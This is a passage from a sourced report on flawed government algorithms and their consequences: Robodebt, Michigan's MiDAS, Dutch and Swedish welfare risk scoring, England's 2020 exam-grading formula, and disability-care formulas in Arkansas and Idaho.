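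### Findings about ministers and officials

The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He knew that the proposal involved averaging and that a few weeks earlier his department had wanted the law changed, but he did not ask why that requirement had disappeared. Morrison "rejected completely" the finding, according to The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception* (2023).

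In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which began investigating in April 2025 and published its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the following March. The Commission found that two public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while the departments were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, during an inquiry into Robodebt in 2017.

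The agency found that the other four, including Morrison, had not acted corruptly. It blamed his failure to notice the misleading advice on shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. The Royal Commission took a harsher view, but it was answering a different question, since a minister can fail in his duty to ask without being corrupt. The Commission believed that if Morrison had asked Wilson, she would have told him that Human Services had apparently given up averaging.

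Nobody faces prosecution as a result of the anti-corruption inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided against sending Withnell's and Wilson's cases to prosecutors because key admissions made to investigators cannot be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. Holmes had also recommended investigations by the federal police, a legal professional body and the public service. These have all finished, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

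The judges' view of what officials knew also changed. In 2021 Justice Murphy saw little sign that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a massive blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In June 2026, when approving a second settlement, Justice Beach thought the case for deliberate or reckless abuse of public office was stronger for the years after 2017 than for 2015. Because of the settlement, these allegations never went to trial either.

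### How MiDAS inferred fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS to decide fraud cases without staff from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and some of the cases dated back to 2007, according to Government Technology. The software followed chains of fixed if-then rules, which the agency called logic trees. In a suit over the system against officials and two contractors, a federal judge wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*).

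MiDAS began by comparing claimants' weekly records with the wages employers reported each quarter. To make the two comparable, the agency averaged each quarter's wages over its weeks. Someone who earned US$6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then claimed benefits for the other eight would appear to have earned US$500 a week while claiming. A consultant had recommended this method only when the employer did not respond and the claimant had no credible earnings information.

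When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to respond if they had chosen electronic contact and 14 if they used paper. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly lied or concealed information. Certain answers had the same result, even if the claimant also indicated that any mistake was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no means of assessing. An older form had warned that not responding would lead to a finding of fraud, but the agency had dropped that warning.

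Many people never saw the agency's questionnaires. The agency posted them to online accounts that claimants had stopped using when their benefits ended, sometimes years before, according to the complaint summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions*. Some claimants were partly responsible. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits.

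After a fraud finding, the agency demanded repayment of the benefits and added a penalty of two to four times that amount, depending on whether the overpayment had reached US$500. Cahoo's penalty was US$28,380 on benefits of US$7,095. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, after which the software sent a demand for payment and could have state and federal tax refunds seized. If the refunds were not enough, the agency could take part of the claimant's wages.

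The case of Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, shows how little human involvement the process required. Records of her fraud findings contain the word "batch", the software's label for an automatic step. The steps took seconds and ran between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The notices went to an address she had left. The agency collected US$5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages over about two years, and she said she did not know about the findings during that time. Mendyk agreed that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. However, she admitted fraud in a 2017 agreement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

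### What the state found when it checked

The error rate most often cited for MiDAS, 93 per cent, comes from a first review made public in December 2016. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that the state had checked only some of them. The review covered about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, according to the Associated Press (2017). Later accounts often leave out this limit; the University of Michigan (2024), for instance, gives 93 per cent as the system's error rate for 2013 to 2015.

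Michigan finished reviewing every fraud penalty from October 2013 to August 2015 that the claimant had not appealed in August 2017, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The last column and bottom row of this table are calculated from the agency's figures.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
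|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

If the first 22,000 cases are among the 40,195, the reversal rate for the remaining automatic cases was about 75 per cent. The state also seems to have changed how it sorted the cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) shows about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement in May 2017, some 5,400 more than in August. The gap in reversal rates between automatic and staff-assisted cases is too wide for this change to explain much of it.

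Michigan said that in most of the reversals, claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have to repay the benefits, but without a penalty of up to four times that amount. Robodebt's invalid debts were a different kind of error, because they concerned whether the person owed money at all.

### Why staff and appeals missed the errors

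The difference between 85 and 44 per cent may overstate the benefit of involving a person, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random and those that reached an investigator may have had stronger evidence from the start. A failure rate of 44 per cent is still very high for decisions involving people. One reason is that staff could decide cases with the same logic trees as the software, so they reached the same conclusion when a questionnaire went unanswered.

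Another problem was that the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. By May 2017 it had overturned 6,872 of the 14,454 staff-assisted findings it had reviewed, and 72 per cent of those reversals involved averaged wages. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging, so staff needed a weekly breakdown from the employer to uphold such a finding, and employers often would not provide one. In another 15 per cent of the reversals, the agency managed to contact the claimant and learned something new. An investigator could have requested the weekly breakdown and contacted the claimant before accusing anyone.

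Michigan's consultant had proposed that MiDAS suggest a decision and an examiner make it, though an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. That requirement would have discouraged disagreement, but the agency went further and removed the examiner from most cases. In Australia, the department could send a debt notice without anyone finding out what the person had earned in the fortnights concerned. In both places, software could produce accusations much faster than officials had been able to investigate them, and the accused had to do the investigating instead.

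Only about 7 per cent of Michigan fraud cases from the period ended in an appeal (4,955, compared with 62,784 that were not appealed). Because notices arrived late or not at all, many people learned of a finding after the 30-day appeal period had passed, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. The plaintiffs, citing the state's auditor general, alleged that the agency left well over 90 per cent of appeal-related calls unanswered. People who did get a hearing had a fair chance of success. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of the agency's decisions of all kinds.

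In Australia, the obstacle was more that the government could lose appeals without changing anything. By 30 May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual benefit decisions, had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government neither changed its method nor appealed to a court, whose ruling could have settled the question for everyone. It was cheaper to lose these cases and keep collecting from the hundreds of thousands of people who had not appealed. Justice Murphy thought the government could have prevented much of the hardship by either following the tribunal's decisions or challenging them. Any appeal system that relies on individuals coming forward has this weakness when the same faulty rule applies to everyone.

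### What officials said in defence

Morrison said that as a minister he set the policy direction and trusted the public service to carry it out. Ministers usually work this way because they cannot check every calculation, but his own department was responsible for the law and policy behind this proposal.

Sharon Moffet-Massey, who ran Michigan's unemployment agency from April 2014, testified that MiDAS had the odd "hiccup" but did what the agency expected. Her testimony appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. She also argued that her staff had no reason to think automating such decisions was prohibited, because nobody had done it before. The federal Department of Labor did not formally object until 2015, which gives her argument some support. But Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit,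 testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his recommendations "went unheeded". It is unclear whether he gave that advice to Moffet-Massey, her predecessor or both.

In August 2015, Moffet-Massey ordered the automatic fraud decisions to stop after employees told her the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, a Labor Department official warned her that every fraud finding needed a full investigation and a chance for the claimant to respond. She replied that her staff had spent countless hours on the federal rules and had found no such limit on automation. The Labor Department formally found a violation in November.

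The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency made the change binding in a court agreement, which it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy found by a computer. MiDAS stayed in use for other work. Bridge Michigan reported that the state eventually awarded Deloitte a US$78 million contract to replace it and expected the new system to take two years.

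## Risk scores that picked people for fraud checks in the Netherlands and Sweden

Robodebt and MiDAS produced debts and fraud findings themselves, whereas a risk score only ranks claimants, and staff investigate those near the top. Agencies defend such scores by saying that a person always makes the final decision, but the score determines who faces an investigation. An investigation can hold up a payment that a family needs for rent, and under a severe law a small mistake can cost a claimant a whole year's benefit.

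### Nine honest people in every ten

When few claimants owe money, most of a score's flags can be wrong, as with the invented agency in the first section, but the score can still do much better than chance. Suppose 2 per cent of 100,000 claimants are committing fraud, and a score catches 60 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest claimants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
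|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| All | 11,000 | 89,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 11,000 people flagged, 9,800, or about 89 per cent, are honest. If the agency had picked 11,000 people at random, it would have found about 220 fraudsters instead of 1,200, so it can truthfully claim that its score is more than five times as good as chance, even though most of the people it investigates have done nothing wrong. For half the flags to be right, it would have to reduce the share of honest claimants it flags from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

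An investigator who knows these figures will treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, because anyone who takes it as evidence of fraud will be wrong most of the time. Whether the claimant can correct that error depends on how much proof the law requires.

### The Dutch childcare benefit

The Dutch state pays working parents a large part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 the Tax Administration's benefits office used a risk classification model to choose which applications its staff reviewed by hand. The model was trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications. It gave reviewers a score but no reasons, so they did not know what to look for.

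One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign nationals living lawfully in the Netherlands can qualify for the benefit, so the office needed to check their right of residence but didn't need to score them on nationality. The authority also objected to officials using nationality to search for organised fraud. The office had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationality, which it should have deleted in 2014. In 2018 it still held them for about 1.4 million people. The office removed nationality from the model that year and stopped using the model in 2020. The authority fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million in 2021.

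The size of the debts came from a different source. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid all of it, the office reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. Take a family with childcare costs of €12,000, a benefit of €10,000 and a contribution of €2,000, of which they can prove only €1,500. Under the all-or-nothing rule they owe €10,000. A proportionate rule would pay the same share of the costs they can prove:

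10,000 × (11,500 / 12,000) = €9,583,

which leaves a debt of €417. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

Officials often classed parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of ordinary payment plans. They also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped the benefits of every parent who used them. In one case, known as CAF 11, about 300 families lost their benefit after officials investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote that these parents had been treated improperly and should receive compensation, but her managers did not act on the advice.

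In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the Tax Administration. Parliament had demanded a harder line on fraud and passed a law with no room for individual circumstances, and judges had upheld the office's interpretation. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state has since set up compensation schemes for the parents.

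The CAF 11 case helps to separate the effects of the model from those of the law, which, as officials and judges applied it, turned a check into a debt of thousands of euros. The families in that case came under suspicion because of the agency they used, so they would have faced ruinous debts even without the model. With a proportionate rule and a working appeal system, the model would still have sent foreign nationals to manual review more often, and some would have waited longer for their money, but few would have lost their homes over a missing receipt.

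### Student grants and the distance to a parent's house

DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it used a risk profile to find students who claimed the higher grant but still lived at home. The profile was a fixed formula with three criteria. It gave higher scores to vocational students than to university students, and to students who were younger or lived closer to their parents. Staff chose cases from the resulting list, and inspectors visited the addresses and sometimes questioned neighbours. Students whom DUO judged to be living at home had to repay the difference and could be fined half that amount.

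The formula contained no information about origin. In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported on a survey of lawyers who had defended several hundred accused students, about 97 per cent of whom had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample, so that figure cannot show how much more often DUO picked one group than another. Stronger evidence came in 2024, when the non-profit Algorithm Audit used national statistics office data on all students with the grant. It found that students with a non-European migration background received high scores and home visits more often than others. They were more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents, both of which raised a student's score.

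DUO had based the criteria on its staff's assumptions and had not tested them on a random sample before using them. It suspended the profile in June 2023. The education minister apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination, and the state later agreed to refund the students. In the childcare case, the Tax Administration could delete the nationality indicator, but DUO's profile had none. Removing distance would have defeated much of the formula's purpose, because a student with a room near the family home can cheat more easily.

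### SyRI and the right to know how the state profiles people

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a legal and technical framework for combining records from different Dutch authorities to find benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and health insurance. An intermediary replaced names with codes and ran the combined files against a risk model. It then restored the identities of people who matched the model, and labour inspectors analysed these cases further. Anyone they considered worth investigating became the subject of a risk report, which authorities could use for up to two years. Municipalities used SyRI in selected neighbourhoods, most of them poor.

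Civil rights groups and the trade union federation FNV sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the district court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that the state could legitimately fight fraud and use new technology to do so. But any interference with private life must be proportionate to its aim, and the state had disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check whether the model worked or discriminated. People did not learn that the state had processed their data, and the law did not require it to tell them.

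The state had also argued that a risk report had no legal consequences of its own, but the court found that a report still significantly affected the person it concerned. The judges were ruling on the legislation, so they did not need to find anyone whom SyRI had wrongly accused. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer and more open welfare-fraud model, but abandoned it after a pilot.

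### Sweden's model for parents of sick children

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, pays parents who miss work to care for a sick child. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency had used machine learning since 2013 to choose some of these parents for checks. Fraud investigators handled the applicants with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative journalism organisation, investigated the system for three years with the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*. The agency refused nearly all their requests for information and declared some figures confidential that it had already printed in its annual reports.

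The journalists got their data from an inspectorate, ISF, which had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat applicants equally. The agency had disputed that finding. The dataset covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases give an estimate of how often each group made mistakes, regardless of the model's scores. This table shows what Lighthouse Reports found.

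| Group compared | How much more often the model picked them | How much more often it picked those with no mistake | Whose flags were more often right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | Over 1.5 times | Over 1.7 times | Men's, by 8% |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times | Foreign background, by 20% |
| No degree, compared with a degree | Over 3.3 times | Over 3 times | No degree, by 19% |
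| Below median income, compared with above | Nearly 3 times | Over 3 times | Below median, by 9% |

The last two columns can both be true even though they seem to conflict, as a simple example shows. In group A, 100 of 1,000 people have made a mistake, and the model flags 100 people and is right about 50. In group B, 50 of 1,000 have made a mistake, and the model flags 40 people and is right about 18. Its flags are right 50 per cent of the time in group A and 45 per cent in group B. Yet 50 of the 900 blameless people in group A (5.6 per cent) face an investigation, compared with 22 of the 950 in group B (2.3 per cent). An agency that cares about how many of its investigations find something will think the model treats group A well, even though a blameless member of group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in group B.

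The agency cannot use that defence for women, because the random checks showed that they made no more mistakes than men, and the model's flags were less reliable for them. The other three groups also made up a larger share of the people flagged than of the mistakes in the random sample, so their higher hit rate does not fully justify the extra checks. The evidence is limited because the data are from 2017, the random sample is fairly small, and the journalists had no access to the model and could not work out why it treated groups differently. They also could not combine characteristics to see, for example, how it treated women with a foreign background.

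### A fairness test that the model could pass

After the inspectorate's criticism, the agency designed its own test. It compares each group's share of the people the model flagged with its share of a random sample. The model fails for a group if the first share is at least double or at most half the second, or if the two differ by more than 30 percentage points. The agency then checks, only for groups where the model failed, whether the group's share of all flags differs by more than 10 percentage points from its share of the correct flags. If the model fails this check too, a unit in the legal department decides whether to use it anyway.

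Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the test. Only people with higher education failed the first step, because their share of the flags was half their share of the random sample. Every group passed the second step, so the model would have gone into use unchanged. The thresholds are very wide. Men made up 44 per cent of the random sample, and their share of the flags could have dropped to just above 22 per cent without failing the test. About three and a half women would then have been investigated for every man.

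The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. Anders Viseth, who oversaw the algorithm, said that being investigated is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the decision. The agency also argued that its models were more accurate than random selection, and that people entitled to a benefit would receive it whether or not they had been flagged. Viseth's argument resembles the one the Dutch state lost with in the SyRI case. It is also weak on the facts, since the agency delays payments during an investigation and some parents were left without money for essentials. The accuracy claim may well be true, but as the base-rate example shows, a score can be much more accurate than random selection and still flag mostly honest people.

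How many of the flagged parents were honest depends on what counts as fraud. The agency estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor (€113 million) of this benefit a year, 800 million of it because of deliberate cheating. It based this on a random sample of applications, 20.2 per cent of which had at least one wrongly paid day. It counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, without investigating intent. On that definition, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications were fraudulent, or about 5 per cent of all applications. With a threshold of four days, the figure falls to just over 6 per cent of the faulty applications, or a little over 1 per cent of the total. If a score had the error rates in the example above, about 76 per cent of its flags would be wrong with the two-day threshold and about 93 per cent with the four-day threshold.

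Court outcomes also suggest that proven fraud is much rarer than suspected fraud. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and referred 1,686, fewer than a third, to the police. The following year prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, fewer than a quarter of which ended in a conviction (166) or a plea bargain (83). The two years' figures do not follow the same people, and some guilty parents may have escaped conviction for lack of evidence of intent.

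### Withdrawn before the regulator could rule

The agency's own data protection officer also warned in 2020 that it had no legal basis for profiling people, according to Computer Weekly. Amnesty International called for the system's immediate withdrawal when the journalists published their findings in November 2024. In May 2025 Försäkringskassan (2025) still described risk profiles as an effective tool against benefit crime and said it used machine learning for them to a limited extent.

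The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened a case in June 2025. Its letter to the agency (*Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*) cited the Lighthouse Reports article as one of its reasons. The agency answered on 5 September that it had stopped using the machine-learning profile just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November, explaining in *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) that the processing it had meant to examine had stopped. It did not rule on whether the model had been lawful during its twelve years of use.

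The regulator's intervention probably led the agency to stop using the profile sooner, although the agency told Computer Weekly that it stopped in order to assess whether the profile complied with the EU's new AI Act. Closing the case spared the regulator a long investigation of a system no longer in use, but it left wrongly investigated parents without an official finding to support a claim. Most would not know they had a claim, because the agency did not tell people that an algorithm had picked them.

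The agency expected to replace the model with employers' reports of when staff were absent. It could then compare the two records to find parents who claimed benefits for days they worked, without guessing from personal characteristics. But in June 2026, nearly a year after the model's withdrawal, Försäkringskassan (2026) was still developing these checks for parental benefits. It reported that the share of faulty applications had fallen since 2024, when it began publicity campaigns that warn everyone equally about periods of extra checks. Other changes may have contributed to the fall.

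Profiling continues in other benefits. According to Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), a risk profile for sickness benefit compares payments with employers' declarations. A pilot combines risk-based selection with analysis of networks between people to target a small group that the agency believes is responsible for most deliberate cheating. The agency reports that the pilot led to larger repayment claims and more police reports than its ordinary checks, but these results do not measure how many innocent people it investigated. The agency also notes that the AI Act's ban on social scoring limits the data it may use in such profiles.

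In July 2026 the Swedish government appointed an inquiry into how agencies may use personal data to prevent wrong payments (Regeringskansliet, *Utredning ska se över myndigheters möjligheter att motverka felaktiga utbetalningar*, 2026). In November 2026 the data protection authority opened a review of an AI tool that the public employment service uses to assess jobseekers for a support programme (Lund, *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI*, 2026).

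## Formulas that set exam grades and hours of home care

A government that withdraws a formula for setting grades or care hours has to make a new decision for everyone the formula covered, because pupils still need grades and disabled people still need home care. Sweden's insurance agency, by contrast, could switch off its risk profile and go on paying parents. England replaced its exam formula within four days in August 2020, but people in Arkansas and Idaho spent years in court after the state cut their support.

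### Why the regulator did not simply accept teachers' grades

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. They included A levels, which most university applicants take at 18, and GCSEs, which pupils take at 16. Instead, teachers estimated the grade each pupil would have achieved in each subject and ranked the pupils within that subject. By June they had sent the exam boards more than five million grades and ranking positions.

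Ofqual, England's exams regulator, found the teachers' grades much too generous overall. They would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent, and the share at A or above from 25.2 to 37.7 per cent, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Almost all the teachers its staff interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so a pupil with a cautious teacher would have lost out to an equally good pupil elsewhere. Ministers had told Ofqual to keep overall results similar to those of earlier years.

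Ofqual therefore adjusted the grades with a fixed formula. It kept the teachers' rankings, because research suggests people are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their results. For larger classes, it ignored the teachers' grades.

### From a school's past results to a pupil's grade

The calculation began with c, the share of a school's earlier pupils who had achieved a given grade or better in the subject. For A levels, this covered three years. Ofqual then adjusted for differences in ability between those pupils and the ones being graded, using a national table of the grades achieved by pupils with similar GCSE results. In its worked example, 78.6 per cent of pupils in the top tenth for GCSE results achieved an A or better, compared with 1.1 per cent in the bottom tenth.

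For the school's earlier pupils, the table gives p, the share who would have reached the grade if the school had followed the national pattern. For this year's pupils it gives q. The school's predicted share is

P = c + r(q − p),

where r is the proportion of pupils with GCSE records, either this year or in the earlier years, whichever is lower. If nobody has a record, r is zero and the school simply repeats its past results. The exam boards then worked down the teachers' ranking, giving out grades so that the shares matched the prediction as closely as possible. Finally they adjusted the boundaries nationally, which could change the grades of pupils close to one.

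In a hypothetical school, 60 pupils took biology over the past three years and none scored above a B. This year 20 pupils are taking it, and r is 0.9.

| Grade or better | Past share (c) | Expected of past pupils (p) | Expected of this year's pupils (q) | Predicted share (P) | Pupils out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 6% | 7% | 0.9% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 20% | 24% | 13.6% | 3 |
| C | 40% | 48% | 52% | 43.6% | 9 |

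The pupil at the top of the ranking gets a B, unless the national adjustment lowers the A boundary far enough to reach her. Her teacher may have given her an A*, but the formula does not use that grade for a class of this size. She may be in the top tenth for GCSE results, a group in which nearly four in five pupils get an A or better, but her record only slightly raises the figures for the whole class. Based on their GCSE results, 6 per cent of the school's earlier pupils were expected to get an A, but none did. The formula carries that underperformance forward, even if the school has just replaced a bad biology teacher.

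### An exception that favoured small classes

The results of a handful of pupils are a poor guide to how the next class will do, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades where numbers were small. It measured size as

H = 1 / (0.5/n + 0.5/m),

where n is the number of pupils this year and m the number in the past results. If H was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, only the formula counted. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − H)/10. A school with 8 pupils this year and 24 in the past three years has an H of 12, so its teachers' grades count for 30 per cent.

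Teachers graded generously, so this tended to favour pupils in small classes. Teachers' grades stood unchanged in the smallest category, which covered 72.4 per cent of the schools and colleges entering pupils for A-level Latin but only 9.1 per cent of those entering pupils for maths. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019 at independent schools, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensives and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual noted that changes differ between types of school every year, but class size probably explains part of this gap. Ofqual had considered lowering other pupils' grades to offset the extra high ones, but decided that this would be unfair to pupils in large classes.

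### What the accuracy tests left out

Ofqual tested 11 approaches on data from 2019, when pupils sat exams. The formula it chose predicted the exact grade for 65 per cent of pupils in A-level biology, 61 per cent in maths, 50 per cent in further maths and 27 per cent in Italian. At schools and colleges with at least 10 entries, the prediction was within one grade for more than 90 per cent of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking.

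The comparison overstates the formula's accuracy, because the tests assumed that teachers ranked their pupils correctly. "Within one grade" is also a loose standard for an exam that decides university places, since an applicant who needs an A and gets a B can lose the offer.

Ofqual found no evidence that the process was biased against any social group. But a formula that is right on average for poorer pupils can still be badly wrong about an individual pupil. Staff reviewed few individual results before publication and expected appeals to deal with the errors, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021). The statistics regulator thought that objections to grades far below the teacher's estimate were predictable and that the checks should have included such cases.

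### Four days in August

When A-level results came out on 13 August, 39.1 per cent of grades (about 281,000 of 718,276) were lower than the teacher's estimate, and only 2.2 per cent were higher. Most of the lowered grades had dropped by one grade (35.6 per cent of all grades), while 3.3 per cent had dropped by two and 0.2 per cent by three or more. Some applicants lost university places as a result, even though national results were better than in 2019, with 27.6 per cent of grades at A or above.

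Ministers had promised that pupils could appeal using their mock exam results. FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco* reports that Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later said this would have given around 85 per cent of pupils their teacher's grade, but only after a very long time. Ofqual's board met at 10 p.m. one evening that weekend, worried that the emerging policies would conflict with its legal duties. By Sunday evening, Ofqual saw no orderly way to continue. On Monday 17 August, Taylor announced that pupils would receive the grades their teachers had submitted (*Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, 2020).

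Each pupil ultimately kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The exam boards had held the teachers' grades since June, so they could reissue results without assessing anyone again. GCSE results had not yet come out, so those pupils received only the revised grades.

### Who paid for the higher grades

By the time of the reversal, universities had already filled many courses using the first results. The reversal meant that more applicants met the terms of their offers, and universities had to find room for them. The government lifted the cap it had placed on student numbers that year, and some universities asked applicants to wait until 2021, which left fewer places for that year's school leavers. In its apology to parliament on 2 September, Ofqual acknowledged the impact on higher and further education providers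 as well as the distress to pupils.

Grades also stayed high for several years. In England, the share of A-level grades at A or above was about 38 per cent in 2020 and 44.3 per cent in 2021, when the government cancelled exams again. It fell to 35.9 per cent in 2022 and 26.5 per cent in 2023, as Ofqual brought standards back towards those of 2019. Someone who took A levels in 2023 may have a lower grade than an equally able person who took them in 2021, and employers see only the grades. The pandemic would have disrupted grading whatever Ofqual did, but the failure of the formula made any statistical correction politically difficult. In January 2021 the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

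### Ofqual's defence and the regulator's review

Ofqual had wanted the 2020 grades to carry "the same currency" as those of other years (*Letter to heads of centre*, 2020). It had a good case, because under the teachers' grades a pupil at a strict school could get a lower grade than an equally good pupil at a generous one. The reversal left that unfairness in place, but it was much harder to see than a downgrade, and nobody could say which pupils had lost out.

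Taylor also argued that calculated grades had been Ofqual's last choice. Ofqual had first advised ministers to hold socially distanced exams or delay them, but the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, then cancelled exams without consulting it further, according to BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*. Taylor called it a "fundamental mistake" to think the public would accept the result. In a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *A-Level row*, he said the approach had lost public confidence even when it was "operating exactly as we had intended". The biology class example supports him, since the top pupil's B was the formula's correct output.

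The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the models used in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland and found that none of the models had won public confidence. It found that the teams had acted with honesty and integrity under severe time pressure. It criticised them for being too confident that a model could predict a single grade for each person, and for explaining the uncertainty poorly. They had also sought too little challenge from outside statisticians. They published the full method only on results day, partly because they feared that publishing it earlier would influence the grades teachers submitted. The review advised ministers to ask whether a model is the right approach, and to test whether the people affected would accept it. If the teams had been more open, the objections would probably have come in the spring, when ministers still had time to choose something else.

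### Hours of care in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas largely used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid needed. The state then introduced a set of fixed rules called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). A nurse filled in a long questionnaire, and software used the answers to put the person in one of about two dozen groups, each with a set number of hours. The nurse could no longer change the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

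When one recipient asked why their hours had fallen, nobody in the state could explain it, according to Johnson and colleagues. The lawsuits that followed uncovered errors in the software. The contractor had used a version of the rules that left out problems related to diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

In May 2018, in *Ledgerwood v. Arkansas Department of Human Services*, a state judge struck down RUGs because the department had not given the public the notice of the change that state rule-making law requires, not because of the system's errors. Such a ruling can stop a system quickly, but the state can adopt the same formula again after giving proper notice.

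Arkansas instead switched in 2019 to an assessment in which nurses add up standard times for tasks such as bathing and dressing. Recipients can check this total more easily than a group assigned by software, because they can dispute the time for a particular task. But the new assessment did not guarantee them more care, and their lawyers complained that it made some people ineligible.

### Support budgets in Idaho

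Idaho used a formula to set yearly support budgets for adults with developmental disabilities on Medicaid, based on needs that assessors recorded for each person. Unlike the Arkansas rules, the formula was a simple model learned from data, with weights that came from a statistical analysis of past cases. After many budgets fell, the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, claiming it was a trade secret, but the court ordered it to do so.

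The developers had thrown away about two-thirds of the historical records because of errors and missing information, and built the formula on the rest. In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away a benefit. The formula produced arbitrary results, and people who wanted to challenge a cut received neither an adequate explanation nor a workable appeal.

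This ruling went further than the Arkansas ruling because Idaho could not have fixed the problem by properly announcing the same formula. Under a settlement approved in 2017, the state agreed to develop a new method and to protect people's budgets in the meantime. The protection helped people immediately, but work on the new method continued for years.

### Why grades took days and care took years

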